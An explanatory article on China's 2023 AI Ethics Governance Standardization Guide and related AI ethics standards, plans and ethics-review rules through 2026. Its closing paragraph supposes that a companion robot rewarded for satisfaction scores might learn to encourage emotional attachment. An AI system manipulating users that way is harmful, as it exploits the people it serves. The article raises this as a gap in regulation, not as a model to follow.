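# China's 2023 Artificial Intelligence Ethics Governance Standardization Guide

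## AI ethics principles and standards planning in China, 2017 to 2022

The Artificial Intelligence Ethics Governance Standardization Guide (人工智能伦理治理标准化指南, "the Guide") is a Chinese document of 2023 about turning ethical principles for artificial intelligence into technical and management standards. The National AI Standardization General Group, which coordinates the country's AI standards work, issued it with the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), a state research institute. The Guide is not itself a standard: SESEC, in *The Plenary Meeting of SAC/TC28/SC42 Artificial Intelligence* (2023), listed it among published research papers. (SESEC is a European-funded project that follows standards work in China.)

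When the Guide appeared, Chinese state bodies had been publishing ethical principles for AI for five years, and a national plan for AI standards had existed for three. There was little connection between the principles and the plan.

### What a standard is and when it binds

A technical standard is a written specification that many parties share, such as a vocabulary, a data format, a test method or a minimum level of performance. A management standard covers how an organisation runs a process, such as assessing risk before releasing a product.

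China's Standardization Law, in the version in force since 2018, recognises national, industry, local, group and enterprise standards. Four kinds matter here.

| Kind | Mark | Issuer | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory national standard | GB | The State Council or the authorities it empowers | Firms must comply |
| Recommended national standard | GB/T | National standards authorities | Voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires it |
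| Industry standard | Sector code, then /T | The ministry in charge of the sector | Recommended |
| Group standard | T/, then the association's code | Industry associations and alliances | Voluntary, for those who agree to adopt it |

Ding, Triolo and Sacks (2018), in *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table*, compared China's domestic standards to a form of regulation, because auditors can check companies against them even when the standards are voluntary, and because many of them fill in the details of a higher-level law.

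Xu (2024), in *China AI Policies and Standardizations*, explained that drafters of national AI standards often try out the content in a group standard first. SESEC reported that if the standards authority thinks a proposed national standard mainly concerns the use of AI in one industry, the proposers may only submit it as an industry standard. Presumably, a general method for measuring bias could become a national standard, while rules for one kind of hospital software would become a health-sector standard.

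A standard, whether binding or voluntary, is of little use to an inspector unless its terms have a definite meaning, and ethical terms such as fairness usually don't. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a university that screens applicants with a model, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women meet the entry requirements. A model that admits exactly those 100 people makes no mistakes, so it passes a test of equal error rates, but it fails a test of equal admission rates because it admits 60 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women. If the entry requirements themselves reflect an old prejudice, the error test will not detect it.

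An inspector cannot check a requirement such as "the system shall be fair" until somebody decides which groups to compare, which rate to compute, on what data, how large a difference counts as a failure, and what records the developer must keep so that an outsider can repeat the calculation. These choices are partly moral. *Global Challenges in the Standardization of Ethics for Trustworthy AI* (Lewis, Hogan et al., 2020) pointed out that societies differ in how they rank rights and trade them off, which makes it hard to write one ethical standard for the whole world. Writing one for a single country is easier, but someone still has to make these choices.

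### The General Group, CESI and the AI subcommittee

The Standardization Administration of China (SAC), the national standards authority, set up the General Group on 18 January 2018. The exact day comes from a weak source, *National Artificial Intelligence Standardization Overall Group established to promote AI standardization process* (2019), an anonymous repost of a newspaper report. A separate source, *new AI standards committee emphasises global collaboration*, by the advisory firm China Policy, supports the month.

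The General Group drafts plans and policies for AI standards and keeps the technical content of different national standards consistent. This coordination is needed because several committees write standards that touch on AI, among them TC260 (cybersecurity) and the committees for robotics and intelligent transport. An expert advisory group under Pan Yunhe, of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, was set up alongside the General Group. The General Group's first head was Zhao Bo, who also headed CESI.

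CESI is a separate organisation under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), whereas the General Group was set up by SAC, which is under the State Administration for Market Regulation.

The national standards come largely from a third body, the AI subcommittee of the National Information Technology Standardization Technical Committee (SAC/TC28/SC42, or SC42). SC42 takes its number from the international AI subcommittee it mirrors, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. It drafts and revises national standards on AI foundations, risk management, trustworthiness, governance and applications. CESI holds its secretariat.

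SC42 was founded in March 2020, according to the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI)'s *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper (2021 Edition)* (2021), though Zhao (2020), writing for SESEC, put it in April. March is the better date because CESI runs the secretariat. SC42 held its first full meeting on 6 August 2020, when it had 48 expert members and 173 member organisations, according to Huanqiu's *全国信标委人工智能分委会成立大会暨第一次全体会议在京召开* (2020). An official of the market regulator told the meeting that the General Group existed to coordinate AI standardization as a whole. The two bodies have stayed distinct, and SESEC reported separate plenary meetings for them in July 2025.

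Formally, the General Group coordinates, SC42 drafts, and CESI does research and keeps the minutes. But CESI also has influence over the other two bodies and the planning itself. Its head led the General Group, its former Party secretary Lin Ning chaired SC42, and its staff compiled the white papers from which much of the planning developed. A document that carries the names of both the General Group and CESI therefore has two institutional sponsors that are hardly independent of each other.

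### The 2018 white paper

The planning goes back to July 2017, when the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Standards were prominent in the plan. Ding and colleagues counted 24 uses of the Chinese word for "standards", compared with 26 of the word for "policy". In December 2017, MIIT issued a three-year action plan that called for a system of AI standards and ways to evaluate AI products.

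On 24 January 2018, six days after the General Group's founding, the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) posted its *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper* (2018). More than 30 companies, universities and other organisations worked on it under SAC's guidance. Ding and colleagues noted that civil society groups of the kind that led similar discussions in the United States were absent.

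*Excerpts from China's 'White Paper on Artificial Intelligence Standardization'* (Ding, 2018) translates the white paper's passages on ethics. They begin with a principle of human interests, under which the final purpose of AI is to benefit human welfare. The drafters used university admissions to illustrate the danger of bias. A model trained on past decisions that discriminated by sex may make the discrimination worse each time someone runs it.

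Next comes a principle of liability. Developers should answer for the technology, and those who apply it should work under a reasonable system of compensation. The drafters placed two further principles beneath this one. Transparency means that people should know how and why a system reached a particular decision, since otherwise nobody can allocate blame for it. "Consistency of rights and responsibilities" is a bargain with industry: firms keep proper records and accept supervision of their algorithms, and in return they may protect their core parameters as trade secrets. (Ding and colleagues count all four as principles of equal rank, which is a fair reading too.)

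The drafters wrote that business and government had not fully put these principles into practice, mainly because engineers and design teams tended to ignore ethical issues and the industry was not used to taking different stakeholders into account. A management standard could help by requiring design teams to hold a review at a set stage, record who took part and keep the result.

The white paper justified standards mostly on commercial grounds, arguing that they would speed up innovation, raise product quality and prevent giant firms from locking in their users. It covered ethics under user safety, mentioning the trolley problem for self-driving cars. In its proposed architecture, safety and ethics formed one strand running across all the technical layers. The white paper also named 23 standards as urgent and listed about 200 that already existed or were in preparation.

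### The eight Governance Principles of 2019

The next statement of principle came from outside the standards bodies. In June 2019 a state expert committee published the National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence's *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019). There are eight:

1. harmony and human-friendliness
2. fairness and justice
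3. inclusion and sharing
4. respect for privacy
5. safety and controllability
6. shared responsibility
7. openness and collaboration
8. agile governance

The principles address a wider range of issues than in 2018. "Inclusion and sharing" includes green development, regional inequality and data monopolies. Under "agile governance", regulators should spot problems early and keep updating their methods. This principle also covers research on the risks of more advanced AI in the future.

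Several of the principles have a recognisable technical core. Under safety and controllability, for example, the committee asked developers to continuously improve how easily their systems can be traced, audited and monitored. A system slightly more interpretable than last year's satisfied this wording, and arguably so did one that remained almost wholly opaque. The committee expected standards to play a part, listing technical standards under shared responsibility among the things that developers and users must obey, but it did not name any.

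### The 2020 standards plan

A year later the government issued the plan for writing them, the *Guidelines for the Construction of a National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Standards* (2020) ("the 2020 standards plan"). The five issuing bodies were the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission's office, the National Development and Reform Commission, the Ministry of Science and Technology, and MIIT. They completed the text on 27 July 2020 and released it in August.

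The plan divides AI standards into eight lettered parts:

- A: terminology, reference architecture, and testing and evaluation
- B: supporting technologies such as big data, cloud computing and sensors
- C: chips, system software and development frameworks
- D: general technologies such as machine learning and knowledge graphs
- E: particular fields such as speech, computer vision and biometrics
- F: products and services, including robots and vehicles
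- G: applications in 16 areas, from manufacturing to courts and gaming
- H: security and ethics

Part H is meant to run through all the others and to supply what the planners called a compliance system for AI.

The planners wanted a settled overall design by 2021, along with preliminary research on more than 20 key standards, with ethics named among the subjects. By 2023 they wanted an initial working system of standards, starting in ten fields that included finance, education, healthcare and justice, and a platform for testing and verifying the standards. The 2023 target lists data, algorithms, systems and services as priorities but not ethics, although the phrase "other key and urgently needed standards" could cover it.

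Part H covers security in much more detail than ethics. The security half has six divisions, covering topics that include models, supply chains, testing methods and products such as smart door locks. Ethics has one short entry, the last of 63 rows in the plan's closing table. According to this entry, ethics standards deal with the effects of AI services on "traditional moral ethics and the legal order". The main text adds little except that research should concentrate on healthcare, transport, emergency rescue and other special industries. Neither passage mentions fairness, transparency or accountability, or the eight principles published the year before. Privacy gets more coverage, but only because the planners put it with security.

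SC42's early work had a similar emphasis. The first four projects that Zhao listed in 2020 dealt with terminology, knowledge graphs, neural network compression and the supply of platform resources. This order was sensible, since people need to agree on what to call a system's parts before they can write tests for it, but it meant that work on ethics would come later. The subcommittee did have a research group on trustworthiness from its first meeting.

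### The Ethical Norms of 2021

The expert committee behind the 2019 principles published *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021) on 25 September 2021. The English translation calls it the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Specialist Committee, which is another rendering of the same Chinese name. The committee set six basic requirements: advance human welfare, promote fairness and justice, protect privacy and security, keep AI controllable and trustworthy, strengthen accountability, and improve ethical literacy. It also set 18 specific requirements for management, research and development, supply, and use.

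Sorting duties by activity was an advance because it made clear who was responsible for them. "Supply" covers production, operation and sales, so the norms apply to vendors as well as laboratories. "Management" includes writing technical standards, so the norms also apply to standards writers.

Some of the norms' wording was also closer to being testable. Under controllability, people have the right to refuse an AI service, withdraw from an interaction with AI at any time, and shut the system down. An inspector can check whether a user is able to withdraw, but there is no obvious comparable check for the requirement at the end of the same paragraph that AI always remain under human control. The norms included no penalties or enforcement procedure.

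### What was missing by 2022

Political backing for AI ethics kept growing, but testing methods lagged well behind. In March 2022, the central offices of the Communist Party and the State Council issued opinions on the ethics of science and technology that made AI a priority area, according to *人工智能伦理治理研究报告* (2023), a report by CAICT, a research academy for information and communications technology.

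The expert committee's guidance on fairness shows the gap between principles and testable standards. In 2019 the committee asked developers to remove prejudice from data and algorithms "as much as possible". In 2021 it asked them to respect and help vulnerable groups and to provide "appropriate alternatives as necessary". An engineer could agree with all of this and still not know whether the admissions model described earlier passes or fails.

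AI standards at the time offered limited guidance on ethics. CESI counted 215 AI standards in July 2021, including projects still being researched or planned. Its 2021 white paper gave 15 group standards as examples. One dealt with visual privacy and another, unfinished, with risk assessment models. The rest covered subjects such as data labelling, server performance and medical image processing, and no title mentioned ethics or fairness. The international subcommittee was also still drafting its reports on bias and ethical concerns in mid-2021, so China was not unusually late.

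AI ethics standards were still at an early stage in 2022. A group standard published that year (T/CESA 1193-2022) set out how to assess an organisation's ability to manage AI risk, and was about as close as that year's standards came to a check on responsible conduct. When SC42 later took up a national standard on the same subject, its secretariat judged the group standard too limited to convert and, SESEC reported, planned to write a completely new draft. A group standard with general rules on trustworthiness came out only in 2023, and the national standard based on it was still under development at the end of that year.

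In *Research on the Construction of Trusted AI Standards System*, Cheng and Peng (2023) described trusted AI as explainable, free of discrimination and secure in its handling of data. They urged China to write an overall outline for trusted AI standards and to strengthen ethical and technical standards together.

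## What the 2023 guide says

The full text of the Guide was not available, so this account relies on two SESEC documents from late 2023. They give the Guide's title, status and the circumstances in which it appeared, but not its ethical criteria, treatment of risk or recommended standards.

### Date, authorship and status

SC42 held a plenary meeting in Xi'an on 22 December 2023. SESEC's report on the meeting listed the Guide as already published, under the English title "Guidelines on AI Ethical Governance Standardization", a nearly word-for-word translation of the Chinese title.

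The Guide may have come out several weeks earlier. *China AI Laws and Regulations, policies and Standards 2023* (Xu, 2023), a set of webinar slides dated 6 November, lists a white paper on the standardization of ethical governance in AI that SC42 had already published. SESEC's December report includes the same white paper in a table of documents that SC42 had helped ministries prepare. The white paper is probably the Guide under another name, since the subject and the subcommittee are the same and each of SESEC's lists has only one published paper on ethics. But SESEC used both titles in one report without connecting them, and Chinese has different words for a guide and a white paper. Xu is SESEC's own expert, so the slides and the report are not independent evidence.

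If the two titles refer to one document, SC42 prepared the Guide to support the Ministry of Science and Technology. SESEC's table lists one other document for that ministry, a set of ethical guidelines for AI research that existed only as a completed draft. The Guide would therefore be part of the government's work on research ethics as well as industrial standard-setting.

SESEC treated the Guide as SC42's work and did not mention the General Group in connection with it. The two bodies and CESI overlap so much that this may not be a real disagreement about who wrote it. SESEC did not name the drafters or the participating companies.

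The Guide is not a standard, so companies have no general duty to follow it. It could still affect them indirectly if drafters turned its recommendations into standards or a regulator borrowed from it.

### The standards under way when it appeared

SESEC listed the Guide alongside six other documents on trustworthy AI.

| Document | Kind | Status in December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness, part 1: general rules (T/CESA 1304-2023) | Group standard | Published |
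| Trustworthiness of computer vision systems (T/CESA 1297-2023) | Group standard | Published |
| Trustworthiness, part 1: general rules | National standard | Under development |
| Risk management capability assessment | National standard | Under development |
| Evaluation of deep learning algorithms | National standard | Under development |
| The Guide | Research paper | Published |
| White paper on the governance and practice of generative AI | Research paper | Published |

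SESEC did not say whether the Guide recommends any of these standards. None of the titles mentions fairness, transparency or accountability, though the general rules may well cover them. "Trustworthiness" is broader than ethics and can include technical reliability. According to Xu, the subcommittee's trustworthiness group worked on testing technology and evaluation methods for hardware, data sets, algorithms and whole systems.

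The subcommittee also had to divide its attention between ethics and other subjects. Fan Kefeng, director of a research centre at CESI, told the December meeting that SC42 would concentrate on large models and the use of AI in industry. The six areas SC42 chose for its next round of standards included AI governance, humanoid robots and matching software to Chinese-made chips.

In October 2022, before the Guide existed, the People's Bank of China issued an industry standard on the ethics of financial technology, according to CAICT's December 2023 report on AI ethics governance. The standard covers seven areas, including data security, openness and fair competition. It applies to financial technology generally rather than AI specifically, but it shows that a Chinese authority could put ethical principles into a formal standard. It does not show whether an inspector could test a bank against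 those principles.

### How CAICT approached the same problem

CAICT's report does not mention the Guide and is not evidence of what the Guide contains, but it shows how far another Chinese research body had progressed on the same problem by the end of 2023.

CAICT traced ethical risks to two stages of a system's life. During research and development, poor data or design can produce bias, leaks of personal information, false output and decisions nobody can explain. Once a product is in use, people may misuse it or rely on it too much, and it may disrupt education and employment. Some harms can begin at either stage or both. A hospital's model might leak patient records because its developers trained it on data they had no consent to use, or because staff later typed confidential notes into it. CAICT concluded that an assessment has to cover the whole life of the system.

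It then proposed four levels of regulation:

- Applications with essentially no ethical impact should face simpler procedures.
- Those with some impact should meet ethical requirements and undergo risk assessment, with clear responsibility for any harm.
- High-risk applications with long-lasting and widespread effects should face stricter supervision.
- Regulators should consider banning applications whose impact is unacceptable.

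The levels are sensible, but I doubt that two assessors would apply them in the same way. A system that recommends videos, for example, could raise the concerns CAICT associated with personalised recommendation: privacy, surveillance and users seeing only a narrow range of material. One assessor might look at the effect on a typical user, find some impact and choose the second level. Another might multiply that small effect by a hundred million users over several years and choose the third. CAICT did not say how many people an effect must reach to be widespread, how long it must last, or whether a small harm to many people counts as much as a serious harm to a few.

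CAICT called for international, group and industry standards with technical indicators for fairness, transparency and explainability, but did not propose any indicators itself. It did not say why it left out national standards, but it may be because they often start out as group standards.

CAICT also described Singapore's 2022 testing framework and toolkit, which combines technical tests with checks on a company's procedures and produces a report for developers, managers and business partners. Combining them makes sense because some ethical requirements concern a system's output and others concern the conduct of the people around it. For instance, a technical test can compare a model's error rates for men and women, but it cannot show whether an employee had the authority to overrule the model.

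CAICT considered medical diagnosis by AI without professional supervision very risky when the system deals directly with patients. It cited draft rules on online medical care that Beijing's health commission published in August 2023. Under the draft, AI software may not replace doctors in providing care, and nobody may use AI to generate prescriptions automatically.

This is much easier to check than a general requirement of human control. If a system issues a prescription that no doctor has seen, two inspectors should both find a violation. They might disagree if a doctor approves the prescription two seconds after the system writes it. One inspector could accept the approval as a medical decision, while the other could consider the prescription effectively automatic. A technical standard could narrow the disagreement by specifying what the doctor must review before approval and what record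 of the review the software must keep.

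## Standards and ethics review rules after the guide, 2023 to 2026

After 2023, Chinese standards bodies and planners wrote voluntary documents on AI ethics, while ministries built a compulsory system of ethics review, in which a committee examines a project and can approve it, ask for changes or refuse it. Ministries issued the general rules for this system on 7 September 2023, two months before the earliest probable record of the Guide, so the system did not originate with the Guide.

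### Ethics in the 2024 standards plan

In June 2024, MIIT, the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission's office, the National Development and Reform Commission and SAC completed a new plan for AI standards ("the 2024 standards plan"). The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it as *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2025). The Ministry of Science and Technology had helped issue the 2020 standards plan but did not sign this one.

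Ethics comes under safety and governance, the last of the plan's seven parts. The plan calls for standards on ethical risk assessment, ethics review, and technical requirements and evaluation methods for fairness and explainability. This was a clear advance on 2020, when ethics had one short entry that did not mention fairness.

The plan's targets for 2026 were more than 50 new national and industry standards, more than 1,000 companies promoting and applying standards, and Chinese participation in writing at least 20 international standards. None of the targets was specific to ethics, so standards for chips, robots and factories could meet all three. The plan cites China's national outline for standardization and its Global AI Governance Initiative as its basis, but not the Guide.

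### Measuring effects on society

*智能社会发展与治理标准化指引（2025版）*, an April 2025 guidance document on standards for an "intelligent society", covers how people and institutions change once they start using a model, which a test of the model cannot show. It divides the effects of AI into three levels.

| Level | Typical uses | Possible effects | What researchers could measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro (individuals) | Self-driving cars, smart homes, customer service | Changes in behaviour, values and relationships | Frequency of use, perceived risk, sense of security |
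| Meso (organisations and industries) | Education, healthcare, finance | Changes in workflow and responsibilities | Sales, production efficiency, speed of response |
| Macro (society) | Digital government, smart cities, emergency management | Changes in public opinion and public services | Speed of government response, economic growth, satisfaction with services |

The drafters wanted researchers to study these effects through social experiments. A research team, a technical team and an organisation that will use the technology first agree on a plan, including how to handle ethical risks. The researchers then decide how to measure each effect. For example, they might measure an effect on daily behaviour by changes in how people travel. They compare an experimental group with a control group, sampling vulnerable people with care, and the findings can inform new standards.

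The experiments are a good idea, but some of the suggested indicators could mislead. At the meso level, the drafters proposed comparing sales before and after a business introduces a recommendation system, but sales would also rise if the system learned to target compulsive shoppers. A micro-level survey might reveal the harm if someone ran one on the same system.

Few of the indicators compare groups of people, and the closest measures how evenly public services reach the population. Fairness appears mainly among the principles, where the drafters called for effective steps against bias and for alternatives for people who cannot use a technology.

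### From general ethics review to AI ethics review

The Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies (2023) issued the general rules, *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (trial measures for science and technology ethics review), in September 2023. The rules cover research on people (including the use of their personal data), research on animals, and other work that may endanger health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. Organisations working in the life sciences, medicine or AI must set up an ethics committee if their research involves an ethically sensitive area. Others may set one up if they need it.

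MIIT published draft measures specifically for AI in August 2025. Ten departments adopted the final version on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. Xinhua announced it on 3 April in *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). Readers can see the main changes by comparing CSET's translation of the draft, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), with Geopolitechs' translation of the final text, *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*.

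| Subject | Draft, August 2025 | Final measures, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics committees | Required where an organisation has the necessary conditions | Required in line with the 2023 measures |
| Privacy | No separate criterion | One of six criteria |
| Training data | Make data more complete and diverse | Use reasonable standards to select data |
| Risk assessment by the applicant | Intended use, misuse and abuse | Expected application |
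| Outside service centres | No rule against checking their own reviews | May not review and re-examine the same project |
| Laws named for penalties | Law on Progress of Science and Technology | The same law, plus those on cybersecurity, data security and personal information |

The departments seem to have loosened one rule by removing the draft's reference to "misuse and abuse", though other differences in phrasing may come from the translators. Under the draft, the developer of a customer service chatbot would have had to consider whether criminals could use it to write scam messages. The final measures let the developer assess only the chatbot's intended use, unless the committee asks for more.

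### How a review works

Universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies are responsible for reviewing their own AI work. The final measures refer back to the 2023 rule, which requires an ethics committee only of organisations that do sensitive research, and they direct organisations without a suitable committee to an outside service centre. A small company may therefore need a review without needing its own committee. Geopolitechs wrote that all of these organisations must establish committees, which is probably too strong.

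A project needs a review if it may pose an ethical risk to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. Other laws and national rules can also require a review. There is no numerical threshold, and because the project leader applies for the review, he or she usually makes the first judgement about risk.

A review then goes through these steps:

1. The project leader submits a plan describing the algorithm, data sources, testing methods and expected users. A risk assessment, an emergency plan and a written commitment to research ethics go with it.
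2. The committee or service centre chooses a procedure. Two members can handle a project whose risks are no greater than those of daily life. In a public emergency, the whole review should normally take no more than 72 hours.
3. Under the general procedure, at least five members meet. They must include people from different fields, such as AI technology, ethics and law.
4. They decide within 30 days of accepting the application, or later if the case is complicated. An applicant who disagrees has three working days to appeal.
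5. The committee checks an approved project again, normally within 12 months. It can suspend or end the project if the risks have changed.

The committee considers six subjects: human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, accountability and privacy. For well-being, it weighs the project's benefits against its risks. For controllability, it asks whether the system can cope with extreme conditions and whether users can intervene. Transparency concerns what the developer discloses about the system's purpose, logic and risks. Accountability depends on logs that let somebody trace what happened at each stage.

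Some projects also need a second review by outside experts. The departments listed three kinds:

- systems that join humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications that can influence public opinion or mobilise people
- highly autonomous decision systems for situations that involve safety or health risks

Geopolitechs traced these categories to the 2023 rules. After the committee gives preliminary approval, a provincial authority or central government department organises a panel of experts, who have 30 days to respond. The committee then makes the final decision based on their opinion. A listed project could spend about 60 days under review even without an extension. Follow-up checks normally take place every six months.

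A system may skip the expert stage, though not the ordinary committee review, if it already goes through registration, filing or approval under the rules for recommendation algorithms, synthetic media or generative AI, and that process includes ethical requirements. MIIT's science and technology department (2026), in *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展*, explained the exemption as a way to reduce the burden on companies. Many systems that can influence public opinion are recommendation services or chatbots, so outside experts may review far fewer of them than the list suggests.

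### The TC260 guidelines of May 2026

On 19 May 2026, six weeks after the review measures came out, TC260 published its Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0. SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* described them as a reference document that creates no new rules.

SESEC's *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005 Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026) lists nine principles:

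1. promoting human well-being
2. respecting the right to life
3. upholding fairness
4. managing risks
5. maintaining openness and transparency
6. protecting privacy and security
7. ensuring control and trustworthiness
8. agile co-governance
9. inclusive and shared benefits

The first five principles on the list are those of the 2023 review measures, and the first seven are those of the 2026 measures, in the same order in both cases. According to SESEC, TC260 said that it had built on existing legal frameworks, so it probably took most of the list from the ministries. The last two principles resemble "agile governance" and "inclusion and sharing" from the 2019 Governance Principles.

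TC260 advised developers not to focus only on performance metrics and to keep their systems traceable. It advised service providers to let people opt out, collect as little data as possible and prepare for emergencies, and it advised users to use AI in moderation. SESEC reported that the guidelines rank national interest and social order highest, ahead of individual well-being. The ranking could matter if, for example, a city wanted a platform to monitor private messages for rumours during a flood and users objected.

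*Guideline calls for human-centric AI* (Jiang and Shi, 2026) reported that CESI helped to draft the guidelines. The other drafters included Tsinghua University, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek. CESI worked on both documents, so some of its staff may plausibly have drawn on the Guide, but there is no direct evidence that they did. Fan Kefeng, by then CESI's vice-president, spoke to the press about job losses, responsibility for decisions and emotional dependence on AI, but the published remarks do not mention the Guide. MIIT also did not name the Guide when it listed the documents that led to the 2026 review measures.

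TC260 has continued to publish on AI safety more broadly. In September it released the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the third version in three years, which has annexes on grading risks, AI agents and trustworthy AI.

### What an organisation must show about fairness

The university admissions model described earlier makes no errors, but it admits 60 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women. Its developer would first have to decide whether it needs a review, because discrimination is not on the list of risks that trigger one. A cautious developer would probably decide that unfair rejection threatens human dignity and apply anyway, but a less cautious one might not.

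If the model goes to a committee, the members ask whether the developer chose the training data by reasonable standards and designed the system reasonably. They also ask what the developer has done to prevent bias, discrimination and "algorithmic exploitation", a phrase Geopolitechs linked to the treatment of delivery and ride-hailing workers. Finally, they consider whether the system makes decisions objectively and gives people inclusive access to opportunities.

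The developer therefore has to show where the admissions records came from, why they are suitable, how the team tested the model and what it did about past prejudice in the data. It also needs logs and a plan for monitoring the model in use, but it does not have to achieve any particular result. One committee could accept equal error rates as proof of fairness, while another could refuse approval because the gap in admission rates meant access was not inclusive. Both decisions would be consistent with the measures. Outside experts would be unlikely to settle the disagreement, because an admissions model does not fit any of the three categories that require outside review.

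The TC260 guidelines would not settle it either. TC260 called for an end to prejudice and discrimination and addressed unfair algorithmic pricing and the protection of children, older people and people with disabilities, but the official summary gives no fairness metric or pass mark. The right to opt out may be more useful to an applicant, since an inspector can at least check whether the university offers another way to apply.

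Industry drafters have tried to be more specific. In January 2026, the Guangxi E-commerce Enterprise Federation (2026) circulated *人工智能大模型行业应用伦理治理指南*, a working draft of a group standard on the use of large models. Under the draft, developers would have to check all their training data for bias by sex, age, ethnicity, religion, health, social status and region, among other characteristics, and write a report on their findings, which an inspector could ask to see. The draft does not define how much imbalance is acceptable, except that developers should keep it within a fairly low range.

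### Enforcement

Critics could fairly say that those who ignored the earlier ethical principles faced no consequences. CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) pointed out this gap in the 2021 norms.

The 2026 measures address much of this criticism. Committees can refuse a project or stop one they have already approved. Organisations must register their committees, and any projects on the expert review list, with a national platform. They must also file annual reports and provide a channel for reporting violations. Authorities investigate breaches and impose penalties under the laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress, or other relevant rules.

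The departments did not set any fines of their own, so an official who discovers that a company skipped its ethics review has to find a penalty in another law. This may be simple if the company also mishandled personal data, but it could be much harder if the company's only failing was not checking whether the model was fair.

A more serious weakness is that most organisations will judge their own projects. The measures require them to let their committees work independently, but a company also supplies its committee's staff, offices and money, and may need the committee's approval to launch a product. Geopolitechs compared the continuing checks to the regulation of medicines, although a drug company cannot approve its own drug. An outside service centre would be more independent, but a company with a suitable committee does not have to use one.

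Outsiders may also find it hard to tell whether reviews are strict. The 2023 measures require openness about the review system and its procedures. The 2026 measures do not require committees to publish their decisions, so a rejected university applicant might never learn that a committee had discussed the model's effect on women.

Geopolitechs went further, writing that companies must submit proof of an ethics review when they register an algorithm, but no article in its own translation contains this requirement. If regulators demand such proof, the requirement must come from another rule or from their practice, and it would give companies a strong commercial reason to take reviews seriously.

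### The missing standards and the 2026 pilot

Committees would make more consistent decisions if they had agreed tests. MIIT acknowledged in April 2026 that ethics standards were incomplete and that companies lacked technical methods and governance tools. The 2026 measures encourage companies, universities and others to help write standards at every level, from group standards to international ones.

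It is unclear how many formal AI ethics standards China has published. The Guangxi draft cites a national standard on assessing ethical risk and dates it to 2023. But a Chinese standards catalogue dates a health-data standard with a slightly lower number to October 2024, so the draft may have the date or the number wrong. The draft is not a reliable guide in any case, since its final clause discusses data sharing between hospitals and was apparently left over from another document.

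MIIT began a pilot programme to develop the reviews and the standards. According to SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review*, it ran from 1 June to 30 November 2026, and each provincial authority nominated one or two cities. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reported that the programme would start in provinces with national pilot zones for AI.

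Cities were to review real projects using existing guidelines on ethical risk assessment and on the ethics of generative AI. SESEC did not say whether those guidelines are formal standards. The programme's goals included more than five standards, at least three expert reviews, a database of risk cases and trials of certification for ethics management systems. Three reviews are enough to test a procedure but too few to show whether different panels would treat similar projects alike. The cities were due to report after the pilot ended, and no results had appeared by early December.

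On the pilot's last day, the Ministry of Science and Technology issued ethics guidelines for developing intelligent robots (Xinhua, *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development*, 2026). Their five principles include fairness. Some requirements are unusually specific for Chinese ethics guidance. Robots must carry a clear sign that they are robots, and Xinhua's Chinese report adds that developers may not train companion robots to prolong use or deepen emotional attachment. An inspector could check the second requirement by reading the developer's training objectives, but a robot rewarded for high satisfaction scores might still learn to encourage attachment.
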